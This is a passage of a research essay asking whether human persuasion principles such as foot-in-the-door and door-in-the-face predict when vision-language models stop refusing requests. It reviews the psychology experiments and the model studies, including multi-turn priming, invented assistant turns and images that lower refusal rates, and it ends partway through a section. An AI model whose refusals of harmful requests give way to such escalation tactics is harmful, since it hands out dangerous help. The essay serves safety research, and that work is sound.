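# Do human influence principles predict when vision-language models stop refusing?

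## How a vision-language model holds a conversation and refuses a request

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Their developers train them to decline some requests, and a reply that does so is called a refusal. Claude refuses to name people in photographs, according to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a panel discussion and asks what the speaker on the left is wearing, then what the speaker seems to be doing. The model answers both questions, and the user then asks who the speaker is. Is the model now less likely to refuse than if the user had asked for the name first? People are often more likely to grant a large request after granting a small one, and social psychologists call the technique of asking in this order foot-in-the-door.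 The psychologist Robert Cialdini groups it under the principle of commitment and consistency, which says that people try to act in line with what they have already said or done. The question is whether this principle, and others like it, can predict which conversations will weaken a model's refusals.

A researcher would measure whether the model accepts the target request, which in the example is the request for the name. The same request with no earlier turns is the direct request, which serves as the baseline. Compliance means doing what was requested, whether or not one's opinion has changed, so researchers can measure a model's compliance without settling whether models have opinions.

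### How an image becomes input

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called a vector. A photograph must also be converted into vectors before the model can use it. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making such models faster, describes the mechanism in most current models as a projector, which maps the encoder's output into the language model's vector space.

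Google's open model Gemma 3 is one example, with figures from *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The encoder cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into square patches 14 pixels wide. This gives 64 rows of 64 patches, or 4,096, and the encoder produces a vector for each. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches then shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, which leaves 256 vectors. The projector converts each of these to the width that the language model uses for words. The 256 "visual tokens" then go into the prompt along with the text.

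Commercial models differ in how many pixels each visual token covers. Anthropic counts one token for every block of 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes up 1,296 tokens. OpenAI uses blocks of 32 by 32 pixels on many of its models, so an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes up 1,024 tokens.

The model then writes its reply one token at a time. If $V$ stands for the visual tokens, $T$ for the text tokens and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ for the tokens of the reply, the probability of a whole reply $Y$ is

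$$p(Y \mid V, T) = \prod_{j} p(y_j \mid V, T, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

Each new token depends on the image, the text and the reply so far. The model generates refusals in the same way. The formula has no separate step for deciding whether to help, although some companies add filters around the model.

### The transcript is the memory

The formula covers a single reply. A conversation is a series of such replies, and the model computes each one afresh. OpenAI describes every text-generation request to its models as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic tells developers to send the full conversational history each time. By the third question about the panel discussion, the application is sending the photograph, the first question and its answer, the second question and its answer, and then the new question. With $v$ for the photograph, $u$ for the user's turns and $r$ for the model's replies,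 the third reply is a draw from

$$p(r_3 \mid v, u_1, r_1, u_2, r_2, u_3).$$

Everything in that list except $u_3$ is the transcript, meaning the earlier turns of the conversation, which the model rereads before each reply. The transcript includes the photograph, which the application supplies along with the old text, so a user can ask about it many turns later without uploading it again. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, don't change between turns.

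Some services hide this from the developer. OpenAI can store a conversation under an identifier and fetch the old turns itself, but it still bills all the earlier input again at every turn because the model has to process it again. If a model produces reasoning before it answers, developers can also carry that reasoning over to later turns, which adds input the user may never see. All of it must fit inside the context window, the maximum number of tokens for one request. A memory feature typically saves notes from past conversations and inserts them into the model's input in new ones. Without such a feature, a new conversation includes nothing from earlier ones.

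According to Anthropic's documentation, a developer can write earlier assistant turns by hand and label them as Claude's. The model's only record of having agreed to something is this labelled text, whereas a person who agreed an hour ago normally remembers doing so. An experimenter can therefore place the same target request after a real agreement, an invented one or none, and keep every other word unchanged. This degree of control is hard to achieve with human participants.

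### Where refusals come from

After its first round of training, a language model continues any kind of text, including harmful text. The ability to refuse is "not innate", according to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), and comes from later training on unsafe requests. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) names two of the usual methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In constitutional training, the developer writes principles and a model assesses replies against them. If the raters or the principles favour refusing a certain kind of request, the model becomes likely to refuse it.

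A model can refuse a request on one attempt and answer the same request on the next. How often this happens matters here because earlier turns have little chance of changing a refusal that never varies. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave six models refused prompts from public test sets four more times each, leaving out the most harmful prompts. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of the refused prompts drew a mixture of refusals and other replies. Most of the rest were stable, at least when the model received them without any earlier conversation.

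This training is done mostly on text. Many multimodal models begin as language models trained on text alone, with vision added afterwards, as *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) notes. Unsafe examples that involve images are also much harder to collect than unsafe sentences, so vision-language models typically inherit their refusals from the language model and get little safety training of their own, according to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions*.

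Vision-language models only partly inherit the refusal behavior of their language models. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 972 requests in two versions, one in text only and one that combined text with an image, and compared refusal rates on the unsafe ones. Two of the four open models tested, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision, refused about 80% of the unsafe requests in text and fewer than half of them with images. Two older models from the LLaVA family fell below 5% with images. The paper also reports drops of 26% for GPT-5.4-mini and 22% for Gemini 3 Flash. Two checks count against the explanation that the image versions were vaguer and the models missed the point. Judge models found the same intent in at least 97% of the pairs, and most of the replies that were not refusals engaged with the unsafe request.

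The researchers attribute the failure to where image inputs land inside the model. Every input has a location in a space of many dimensions, and safety training on text creates a boundary in that space beyond which the model refuses. The boundary still works for images. When the researchers artificially pushed an image input across it, the model refused, even if the request was innocent. But most unsafe image inputs land on the side where the model doesn't refuse. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports a result consistent with this explanation. Among several open models, those whose image and text vectors lay further apart were more likely to answer harmful prompts. This correlation between models is weaker evidence than the pushing experiment.

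Adding an image can also make refusals more common. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank white image to requests without changing the text. On harmless requests that touch on sensitive topics, the refusal rate rose from 12% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o mini and from 11% to 34% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It hardly changed for a fourth commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Plainly neutral requests were almost unaffected on three of the four, and among open models the effect was sometimes large, sometimes absent and in places reversed. These results are compatible with *MMAligner*, because the image there helps to convey the request, while a blank image conveys nothing. A study of conversations therefore needs to include the same image in the direct request as in the long conversation. Otherwise it can't separate the effect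 of the image from the effect of the earlier turns.

### How studies score a reply

A person or an automated grader has to decide whether a reply counts as a refusal. Models often hedge by giving a general outline without the details that would make it usable. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven of Cialdini's principles, therefore scored replies as no compliance, partial compliance or full compliance. Jordan used "complied", "partial" and "refused", plus "clarify" for replies that only ask a question back. *SafeMT* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a test set of conversations with images, sorted replies into safe and unsafe. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used scales from 1 to 5, scoring unsafe conversations for safety awareness and innocent ones for helpfulness, so that a model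 could not score well on both by refusing everything.

Because there were thousands of replies to read, all four studies used a judge model, a second language model that receives the reply together with written criteria and outputs a label. The researchers then compare a sample of its labels with human ones. Zhu and colleagues found 89% agreement. Jordan used two judges from companies other than the tested model's developer and counted a reply as compliance only if both judges labelled it that way. Where the two judges agreed, their label matched a human reader's 91% of the time. In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges labelled the reply a refusal or a partial answer and the human labelled it compliance.

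An error of that kind does little harm when an effect is large. Jordan recomputed the results under five scoring rules, and for eight of nine models the estimate moved by at most 2.5 percentage points. For the ninth, Gemini 3 Flash, a more lenient rule changed the sign of an effect that was already close to zero. How much of the conversation the judge reads also matters. Jordan's judges received only the final request and the reply, which keeps the earlier turns from influencing the verdict. Liu and colleagues' judges needed the whole conversation, because the harm in that test set often shows only when the turns are read together.

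Once the labels are in, there are two common ways to express an effect. The simpler is the difference in percentage points. Across their seven principles, Meincke and colleagues report that compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%, which is 16 percentage points (and, confusingly, a 45% increase relative to where it started). The other is the odds ratio. The odds of compliance are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, and the odds ratio compares the odds under a tactic, at rate $p_1$, with the odds at baseline, at rate $p_0$:

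$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The rise from 35.3% to 51.3% has an odds ratio of about 1.9. A rise from 2% to 18% is also 16 points, but its odds ratio is nearly 11.

The distinction matters because syntheses of the human experiments often use odds ratios, while the model studies mostly use points. In the door-in-the-face technique, the requester makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. Jordan cites the original field experiment, in which 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger, against 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one. The difference is 33 points, or an odds ratio of 5. A later synthesis of many such experiments found an odds ratio of 1.46, which would raise compliance from 16.7% to about 23%, from 50% to about 59%, or from 90% to about 93%. Baselines also vary widely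 among models. On one set of 60 questions, Jordan's nine models complied with the direct request between 3.7% and 58.8% of the time, and a model that starts at 3.7% cannot fall by 15 points.

### What counts as a prediction

Almost any result can be made to fit some influence principle after the fact. Consistency can explain why a model grants a request after granting a similar one, and also why it refuses a request after refusing a similar one. If the model grants a request after refusing a larger one, the door-in-the-face effect can explain that too, since the user has made a concession and the model has reciprocated. A principle predicts only if it rules something out beforehand, which here means meeting three requirements.

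A prediction must state whether a given kind of earlier turn will make the model more or less likely to comply with the target request than if it were asked directly. It must also state which tactics are stronger than others. Ranking tactics is difficult because a principle can be tested only through an operationalisation, the particular wording or procedure that puts it into practice, and a weak result may be due to the wording. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading their results as a general ranking of the principles.

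Lastly, it must state the conditions under which the effect vanishes. This is probably the most telling requirement, because the conditions come from the proposed cause. For example, the human door-in-the-face effect depends on the second request following without delay. But a delay may not change a model's input at all. If the application adds no timestamp, the transcript is the same after an hour's pause as after a second's. Anyone who applies the principle to models has to say what, if anything, replaces the delay.

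There are three views on whether human influence principles predict when vision-language models stop refusing. The first is that models trained on human writing have acquired human responses to influence, which Meincke and colleagues call "parahuman", so the human findings should largely apply to them. The second is that a model continues the transcript it receives and has no commitment to keep, so the text of the earlier turns matters regardless of who wrote it. The third, which draws on Jordan's results, is that the name of a tactic predicts little unless we also know the model, the wording and the content of the target request.

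## What the human experiments on compliance found

Cialdini sorts the ways of winning agreement into seven principles. People return favours (reciprocity), act in line with what they have said or done (commitment and consistency), follow what others do (social proof), defer to experts (authority), agree with people they like (liking), want what is running out (scarcity) and side with members of their own group (unity). Most of these can work within a single message. The commitment and consistency principle underlies the foot-in-the-door technique, and reciprocity underlies door-in-the-face. Both techniques depend on the order of requests, so these two principles matter most for long conversations.

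### A small request before a larger one

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the first foot-in-the-door experiments in 1966. In one, they telephoned 156 women in Palo Alto, California, picked at random from the directory. Their large request was to let five or six men into the house for two hours to count and classify the household products. Of the women who heard only this request, 22% agreed. Another group had received a call three days earlier asking them to answer a few questions about the soap they used. In that group, 52.8% agreed to the visit.

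The earlier call might have worked only because it made the organisation familiar, so Freedman and Fraser added two more groups. In one, the caller asked for the soap interview and told women who agreed that he was only lining up respondents and would call back if needed. Later, 33.3% of this group agreed to the visit. In the other, the caller described the organisation and asked for nothing, and 27.8% agreed. Neither figure differed significantly from the 22% baseline, so neither familiarity nor agreeing to an interview that never took place clearly increased compliance.

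The better-known experiment asked residents to put up a large, badly lettered safe-driving sign in their front yards, where it would hide much of the house. Only 16.7% of those who heard this request alone agreed. Other residents were first asked for one of four small favours, and two weeks later a different researcher asked them to put up the large sign. Of those first asked to display a three-inch safe-driving sign, 76.0% agreed to the large one. The rate was between 47% and 48% after each of the other three favours, which were signing a petition on safe driving, displaying a small "Keep California Beautiful" sign and signing a petition on that theme. The effect was therefore largest when the two requests matched in both topic and task, but even a petition on another subject nearly tripled the rate. The groups were small, though, and the 76.0% and 16.7% represent 19 of 25 people and 4 of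 24.

Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of the 1966 paper, points out that these percentages cover everyone the researchers approached, whether or not they granted the small request. This makes the comparison fair, because people who grant small favours are probably more obliging to begin with. Comparing only those people with the control group would show a difference even if the small request had done nothing. In the telephone experiment, about a third of the women refused the soap questions, and none of them later agreed to the visit. Researchers studying models must likewise decide whether to count conversations in which the model refuses one of the early turns.

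The technique has not replicated reliably. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated the household-products experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. The small request raised compliance in Ukraine in 2003 but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Overall compliance also fell over the decade. The problem may lie more with how the experiment tests the principle than with the principle itself. Letting half a dozen unknown men into one's home probably sounds more alarming now than it did in 1966, and a small request beforehand can't raise compliance much when almost everyone finds the large one unacceptable.

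### A larger request before a smaller one

The field experiment that Jordan cites comes from the first series on door-in-the-face, which Cialdini and his colleagues published in 1975. They approached 72 students at Arizona State University. Of the students asked only to take a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo, 16.7% agreed. The researchers first asked other students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over two years. All of them refused, but 50.0% agreed to the zoo trip when the researchers then proposed it.

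Only a small part of the effect comes from an afternoon at the zoo looking easy next to two years of counselling. When the researchers described both tasks to a third group of students and let them choose between them, 25% chose the zoo and nobody chose the counselling.

Another experiment in the series tested whether persistence alone increased compliance. The researchers asked 24 people to take the young offenders to a museum for two hours and then, whatever the answer, to take them to the zoo for two hours. Nearly everyone gave the same answer both times. Eight agreed to the museum, and seven of them also agreed to the zoo. Of the 16 who refused the museum, only one agreed to the zoo. Overall, 33.3% agreed to the zoo trip, about the same as when it was the only request. Asking twice therefore did not increase agreement when the second request was as large as the first.

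The zoo experiment has held up better than the household one. In 2021, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, in *Does social psychology persist over half a century*, put the original questions to 410 people on the University of Cologne campus, several times as many as in 1975. They found "almost the exact same data pattern", as Genschow writes in SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*. It is the only replication of the 1975 paper recorded in an atlas of replications, FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*.

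### How large the effects are

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, find much smaller effects than these famous results. They put the door-in-the-face effect at a correlation ($r$) of about .07 to .15, where 0 would mean that the technique made no difference and 1 that it determined every answer. If two groups of equal size agree about half the time on average, $r$ roughly equals the difference between their rates, so this range means a difference of about 7 to 15 percentage points. The 1975 experiment corresponds to an $r$ of about .35. The pooled odds ratio of 1.46 corresponds to about .10, which is within the meta-analytic range.

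Foot-in-the-door is no stronger than door-in-the-face. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski note that its meta-analytic effects also tend to be low and that no later study has found an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's. Pascual and Guéguen (2005) pooled 22 studies that compared the two techniques on similar target requests and found no significant difference, so a ranking based on the human experiments would have to rank them equally.

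The zoo experiment replicated well despite the small average effect because Genschow and colleagues repeated a favourable version of the technique, in which one person made both requests, for a good cause and without a pause between them. The averages also include experiments without these advantages. The averages for agreement may also overstate what people go on to do. According to Medical Xpress (2012), a meta-analysis led by Thomas Feeley found that door-in-the-face gets people to say yes but is far less successful at getting them to hand over money. A model's reply usually either contains what the user asked for or leaves it out, so the weaker human results on what people do may be a better guide than the results on what they agree to.

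### Why granting a small request might lead to a larger one

Psychologists have proposed several causes for the foot-in-the-door effect, and each implies different conditions under which it should vanish.

Freedman and Fraser suspected that people who grant a small favour come to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things. Daryl Bem later developed this idea into self-perception theory, which holds that people learn about their own attitudes partly by observing their own behaviour, as an outsider would. On this account, someone who signs a petition looks for a reason, finds that nobody paid or forced her, and decides that she cares about such causes. The larger request then fits her new view of herself.

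If this is right, an obvious outside reason for doing the small favour should cancel the effect. Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir (1979) telephoned people for a five-minute talk about pedestrian safety and offered half of them $1.50. Two days later, someone else asked for a 25-minute interview. Among those who had helped without payment, 64.3% agreed, compared with 45% of people who had not received the first call and 33.3% of those offered money.

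Seymour Uranowitz (1975) found a similar pattern without any payment. He asked shoppers to guard his bag while he looked for something he had lost, and then had another person drop a parcel. When he had claimed to be looking for a lost dollar bill, a weak reason for needing help, 80% of the shoppers told the other person about the parcel, compared with 45% when he had claimed to be looking for his wallet. Among shoppers he hadn't asked for anything, 35% did.

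The most direct test found evidence against the theory. Donald Gorassini and James Olson (1995) asked people for a small favour, then measured how altruistic they considered themselves and whether they granted a larger request. On average, the favour increased both self-rated altruism and compliance, but the people who came to see themselves as more altruistic were no more likely to grant the larger request than the control group.

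The timing of the inference is also a problem. Dolinski (2009) showed in two simple studies that people receive several requests a day and turn some of them down, so it is hard to see why a few questions about soap should outweigh all the requests of the following days. He suggests that people draw a conclusion about themselves only when a large request arrives, after they recall granting a similar one and find no outside reason for it. This version is easier to apply to a model because it depends on looking back at a record of past behaviour, and a model rereads its transcript before every reply.

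Cialdini's explanation is that people remember saying yes and dislike contradicting themselves, which doesn't require a change of self-image. The effect should then be larger in people who care more about consistency, which Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) measured with a questionnaire. They telephoned people and asked them to fill in a 50-item survey, after first asking some of them to answer three questions about television. Among people with a strong preference for consistency, 66% agreed to the survey after the small request and 50% agreed without it. Among the rest, 68% agreed after the small request and 71% without it.

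This is the most specific support for the consistency principle, but it isn't strong. With about 50 people in each of the two high-preference groups, chance alone would produce a 16-point gap about one time in ten. The small request also only raised these people's agreement to the rate at which everyone else agreed anyway.

Eisenberg, Cialdini and colleagues (1987) tested the idea on children. Earlier work suggested that children under seven cannot yet use their past behaviour to predict how they will act. The researchers first asked children to give up one of six toy coupons for poor children, and a day or two later asked them to sort coloured paper for children in hospital instead of playing. The first request had no effect on five- and six-year-olds, a borderline effect on seven- and eight-year-olds, and a clear effect on ten- and eleven-year-olds. The result fits both self-perception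 and consistency, since both require a child to connect her past behaviour with what she should do now.

Cialdini says that a commitment binds most when it is active, public, effortful and freely chosen. Freedman and Fraser's telephone experiment fits the part about effort, because answering the questions increased later compliance more than just agreeing to answer them. A related technique is the low-ball, in which someone accepts an attractive deal and then learns of a hidden drawback. According to Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology*, the technique fails if the person has not committed to the original deal first.

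Earlier questions can raise compliance even when answering them doesn't commit people to the later request. Guéguen and colleagues (2013) stopped men in the street and asked them to take home a 45-question survey about food. When this was the only request, 30% agreed. Other men first answered eight questions about odd jobs in the home, such as assembling a storage unit, which the researchers had written to draw either mostly "yes" or mostly "no". After mostly "no" answers, 60% took the survey, and after mostly "yes" answers, more than 83% did. Dolinski suggests that saying "yes" repeatedly makes another "yes" more likely. If so, people sometimes continue a pattern too, and a model that does the same is not necessarily behaving unlike a person.

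### When the techniques weaken or reverse

A delay between the two requests weakens door-in-the-face much more than foot-in-the-door. Foot-in-the-door still worked after two weeks in the road-sign experiment, and in meta-analyses the length of the gap makes little difference. To test door-in-the-face, Cann, Sherman and Elkes (1975) asked people to hand out 15 road-safety brochures to their friends, and 62% agreed. Among people who had just refused to spend two hours counting cars, nearly 90% agreed. When the researchers waited seven to ten days after that refusal, only half did. In a later restaurant experiment by Guéguen and colleagues, customers who had declined dessert were more likely to order tea or coffee if the waitress offered it at once, but not if she came back three minutes later.

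Door-in-the-face and foot-in-the-door also differ in whether the same person must make both requests. Door-in-the-face stops working if someone else makes the smaller request, as reciprocity predicts, because that person has conceded nothing. Foot-in-the-door worked with either one requester or two in a meta-analysis by Fern, Monroe and Avila (1986). Simply Psychology lists a single requester among the conditions under which it fails, but the meta-analysis is better evidence. The single-requester result matters here because a conversation with a model normally has only one user.

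An excessive first request spoils foot-in-the-door because people refuse it, and those who refuse the first request almost always refuse the next. It is less clear whether an excessive first request spoils door-in-the-face. Cialdini warns that a first request so extreme that it looks insincere will backfire, because withdrawing it doesn't count as a concession. But Abrahams and Bell (1994) first asked people for either 10 or 30 hours of help with an AIDS charity, then asked them to sponsor a march, and found no difference between the two versions. Across both, 66.4% agreed to sponsor the march, compared with 25.9% of those who received only that request.

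Meta-analyses likewise find no link between the size of the concession and the size of the effect. This is a problem for the reciprocity explanation, since a larger concession should create a stronger obligation. O'Keefe and Figge (1997) proposed instead that people feel guilty about turning down a good cause and that agreeing to the smaller favour relieves the guilt. This would explain why the effect fades with time and why it is weaker for commercial requests than for charitable ones. It doesn't explain why a similar request from someone else brings no relief.

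Recognising the tactic should weaken it too. Cialdini advises readers not to feel obliged to return a concession once they recognise it as a sales trick. This is advice, not a measured effect, but psychologists are concerned enough about recognition to exclude participants who guess what an experiment is about. A language model's training text probably includes descriptions of both techniques, so in this respect the model resembles a participant who has already read about them.

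The experiments that bear most directly on refusals used requests that people consider wrong. Magdalena Paska (2002) asked drivers in a supermarket car park to sign a petition for abolishing the parking spaces reserved for disabled people, and 37.5% signed. She first asked other drivers to help collect signatures. All of them refused, and only 12.5% then signed the petition. In a second experiment, about a third of students signed a petition against public support for the homeless when she simply handed it to them, but none signed after refusing to join a protest for the same cause.

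In these two experiments, door-in-the-face reduced compliance. One plausible reason is that people who had just refused on moral grounds would contradict themselves by signing, and this outweighed any sense that they owed a concession. Two experiments aren't enough to settle the point, but they are the closest human parallel to a user who asks for something harmful, is refused, and then asks for something less harmful. Most of the other experiments asked for help with charities, surveys or public campaigns, so using the human findings to predict responses to harmful requests means applying them well beyond the kind of request studied.

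The lack of face-to-face contact is a smaller obstacle, because experiments by Guéguen show that a sequence of requests can work through text alone. Students who had helped a stranger with a computer file by email were more willing to complete an online survey for that person. Visitors to a charity's website clicked on more links to charities after declining a larger request on an earlier page, though that study did not measure donations.

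### Free choice and the 2024 replication

Much of the support for the claim that a commitment binds more when it is freely chosen comes from research on cognitive dissonance. Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that holding two inconsistent thoughts is unpleasant and that people change one of them to relieve the discomfort. To test this, psychologists often ask students to write an essay against their own opinion, a procedure called induced compliance. In the classic result, students who are told they can decline move further towards the essay's position than students who are simply told to write it. The usual explanation is that students who were told to write the essay can blame the experimenter for the contradiction.

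*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of this claim so far, with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Its design came from a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper with ten people in each group. In most laboratories, the unwelcome position was a rise in tuition fees. One group wrote arguments for the rise after the experimenter reminded them that taking part was "completely up to you". The experimenter instructed a second group to write the same kind of arguments. A third group, also free to decline, suggested other policies for the university to examine. Afterwards, the students rated their support for the fee rise from 1 to 9.

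The reminder changed how free the students felt. On a nine-point scale, those who heard it rated their freedom to decline the essay at 6.50, against 4.44 for those under instruction. It made no difference to their opinions. Average support for the fee rise was 2.60 with the reminder and 2.66 without it. Psychologists express such gaps as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation:

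$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}.$$

The effect of free choice was $d$ = −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), whereas Croyle and Cooper had reported 2.40. Arguing for the rise did increase support for it, by about half a point on the scale ($d$ = 0.26) from the average of 2.14 among students who wrote about other policies.

Critics replied that the instructed students may have felt too free. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones noted that these students rated their freedom close to the middle of the scale on average, so they could have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that nine earlier studies had even higher ratings in their low-choice groups and still reported support for the theory. Most of the earlier induced-compliance experiments they listed had fewer than 25 people per group. Groups that small produce unreliable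 estimates, so a literature based on them can easily contain inflated effects.

Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the same data by how free each student reported feeling, regardless of assigned group. Among those who wrote for the fee rise, only students who reported high freedom had aligned their opinions with the essay. This fits the idea that feeling free to choose matters for opinion change, but the evidence is a correlation. Sleegers and colleagues suggest that students with strong views may feel less free when writing against them and may also be less likely to change them. The experiment made one group feel freer than the other by two points on a nine-point scale, but this did not produce a corresponding difference in opinions.

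The role of discomfort is also in doubt. Students who argued for the fee rise reported more inner conflict than those who wrote about other policies, as dissonance theory predicts. The theory also holds that this discomfort drives attitude change, but among students who wrote for the rise freely, those who felt most conflicted supported it least. Vaidis and colleagues consider several other explanations, including self-persuasion, in which people are moved by their own arguments.

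The result supports including "active" in Cialdini's list and counts against including "freely chosen". The evidence is indirect, because the students reported an opinion and nobody asked them for a further favour. Payment still weakened foot-in-the-door in the experiments on compliance, so an outside reason may matter even if a reminder of one's freedom doesn't. Whether free choice matters is therefore an open question when applying the principle to models.

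### What the human account predicts for a model

The table turns these findings into predictions about a model's compliance with the target request. One prediction replaces the delay in the human experiments with a stretch of unrelated turns, and another replaces payment with an instruction from the developer to answer the earlier questions.

| Human finding | Prediction for a model | Result that would count against it |
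|---|---|---|
| A small request first raises compliance (22% to 52.8% for the home visit) | Compliance is higher after harmless, related turns than with the direct request, counting conversations in which the model refused an early turn | No change, or a fall |
| Average effects are small (odds ratio of 1.46 for door-in-the-face) | The shifts are modest across many wordings | Odds ratios of 5 or 10 across many wordings, which would suggest another cause |
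| Doing a small favour works better than promising one (52.8% against 33.3%) | Completing a small task has more effect than agreeing to do it | A bare promise works as well |
| Contact without a favour does little (27.8% against 22%) | The model's own earlier answers matter, and the same material supplied by the user has little effect | The same text works whoever wrote it |
| A matching topic and task work best, but an unrelated good cause also works (76.0% and about 47%, against 16.7%) | Related turns have the largest effect and unrelated favours a smaller one | Only turns close to the target's topic have any effect |
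| An outside reason for the small favour cancels the effect (33.3% after payment, 64.3% without) | The effect shrinks or disappears if the developer instructed the model to answer the earlier turns | The effect is just as large |
| Free choice should strengthen a commitment, according to Cialdini, but made no difference to opinions in 2024 | On Cialdini's account, telling the model that it may decline the small request strengthens the effect. On the 2024 result, it makes no difference | A stronger effect counts against extending the 2024 result, and no difference counts against Cialdini's account |
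| Only people with a strong preference for consistency show the effect (50% to 66%) | Models that stick to their earlier answers in other tests show a larger effect | The two are unrelated |
| After a refusal, a smaller request succeeds more often but an equal one does not | For harmless requests, retreating to a smaller one raises compliance and repeating one of the same size does not | Repetition works as well as retreat |
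| Door-in-the-face disappears with a new requester or a delay | The effect disappears if another user makes the smaller request, or after unrelated turns | The effect persists |
| Door-in-the-face reverses when people consider the request wrong (37.5% to 12.5%) | Refusing a very harmful request makes the model less likely to grant a less harmful one | Compliance rises |

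## The case that models respond to influence as people do

Testing these predictions makes sense only if there is some reason to expect human findings to hold for a machine. Meincke and colleagues, a group led from the Wharton School with Cialdini as a co-author, believe there is. They think models pick up human habits of influence from human writing and that training on human feedback strengthens those habits, producing what they call "parahuman" behaviour. In *Call Me A Jerk*, the first of the group's two studies, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) write that such a model acts "as if" it felt embarrassment or wanted to fit in, without claiming that it feels anything.

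### How human habits could enter a model

Much of the text that a language model learns from shows people influencing one another. An expert gives an instruction and others follow it. Someone does a favour, asks for one in return and gets it. If cues like these usually come before agreement, a model that has learned the pattern should make agreement more probable whenever the cue is present. With $R$ for the request, $c$ for wording that contains the cue and $c_0$ for similar wording without it, the prediction is

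$$P(\text{compliance} \mid c, R) > P(\text{compliance} \mid c_0, R).$$

In the 2025 paper, Meincke and colleagues made this argument for each of the seven principles. For authority, they noted that titles and credentials often come before words such as "should" and "must". For commitment, they noted that thanks for past support often come before a further request of the same kind. These are plausible guesses about the training text, but the researchers didn't count how often the patterns occur. The same text also describes people who see through flattery, distrust strangers and hang up on salesmen. The argument is therefore a reason to expect an effect, but it doesn't predict the effect's size, and the direction depends on which pattern is more common in similar situations.

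Meincke and colleagues suggest that feedback training unintentionally teaches models to defer to experts and return favours, because raters who reward polite and cooperative replies also favour ones that follow social norms. If so, a model should respond more strongly to influence after feedback training than before it. Neither of their studies tests this, because every model in them had already gone through such training. The researchers say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models and offer this account as the most plausible one.

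Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that a model is more likely to do something if a survey of people recommends it, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. This fits the account, since the crowds people follow in human writing are made up of people. But the group's 2025 prompts for social proof cited the share of language models that had complied with similar requests, and compliance with one of the two requests rose from 1.0% to 17.5% when that share was high instead of low. The contrast between people and AIs evidently doesn't hold for every model and wording.

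*AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026) describes simulated conversations in which lower-status AI agents were more likely to follow harmful requests, as the authority principle predicts.

The 2025 paper also cites an experiment by Lehr and colleagues in which GPT-4o shifted its stated beliefs to fit its earlier behaviour, with free choice affecting the result as it does in the classic account of dissonance. The 2024 replication found no such effect in people. If both results hold, GPT-4o behaves more like the textbook description of people than like actual people. That would be unsurprising in a system that learned about people by reading, but it complicates prediction, because popular accounts of influence might then be a better guide to a model's behaviour than the latest replications.

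### The preliminary study

The 2025 experiment used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that answers without a separate reasoning step. The researchers asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. For each principle, they wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that didn't. They ran 1,000 conversations for each combination of request, principle and prompt type, or 28,000 in total. A judge model marked whether each reply complied. Compliance averaged 33.4% with the control prompts and 72.1% with the persuasive ones.

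The effect shrank as the researchers widened the test. In 70,000 further conversations about three more insults and two more substances, compliance rose by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 39. They then tried GPT-4o, a larger model, on all seven requests. The model always complied with the control prompt in 12 of the 49 combinations of request and principle, and never complied with either prompt in another 10. The researchers set these 22 aside, and in the remaining 27 compliance rose from 23% to 33%.

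Setting aside the 22 combinations makes the principles look stronger than they were on this model. If those combinations count as no effect, the average rise drops to about 6 points. Even among the 27, nearly all of the rise came from the insults, at about 15 points, compared with less than 2 for the drug requests. Meincke and colleagues described their findings as an "existence proof", which seems right. The study showed that influence techniques can greatly change what one model does, but left open how many other models they would work on.

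### The 2026 experiment

The follow-up study, which Jordan describes as preregistered, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three produced reasoning before they answered. The researchers dropped the insults and asked only for help making regulated substances.

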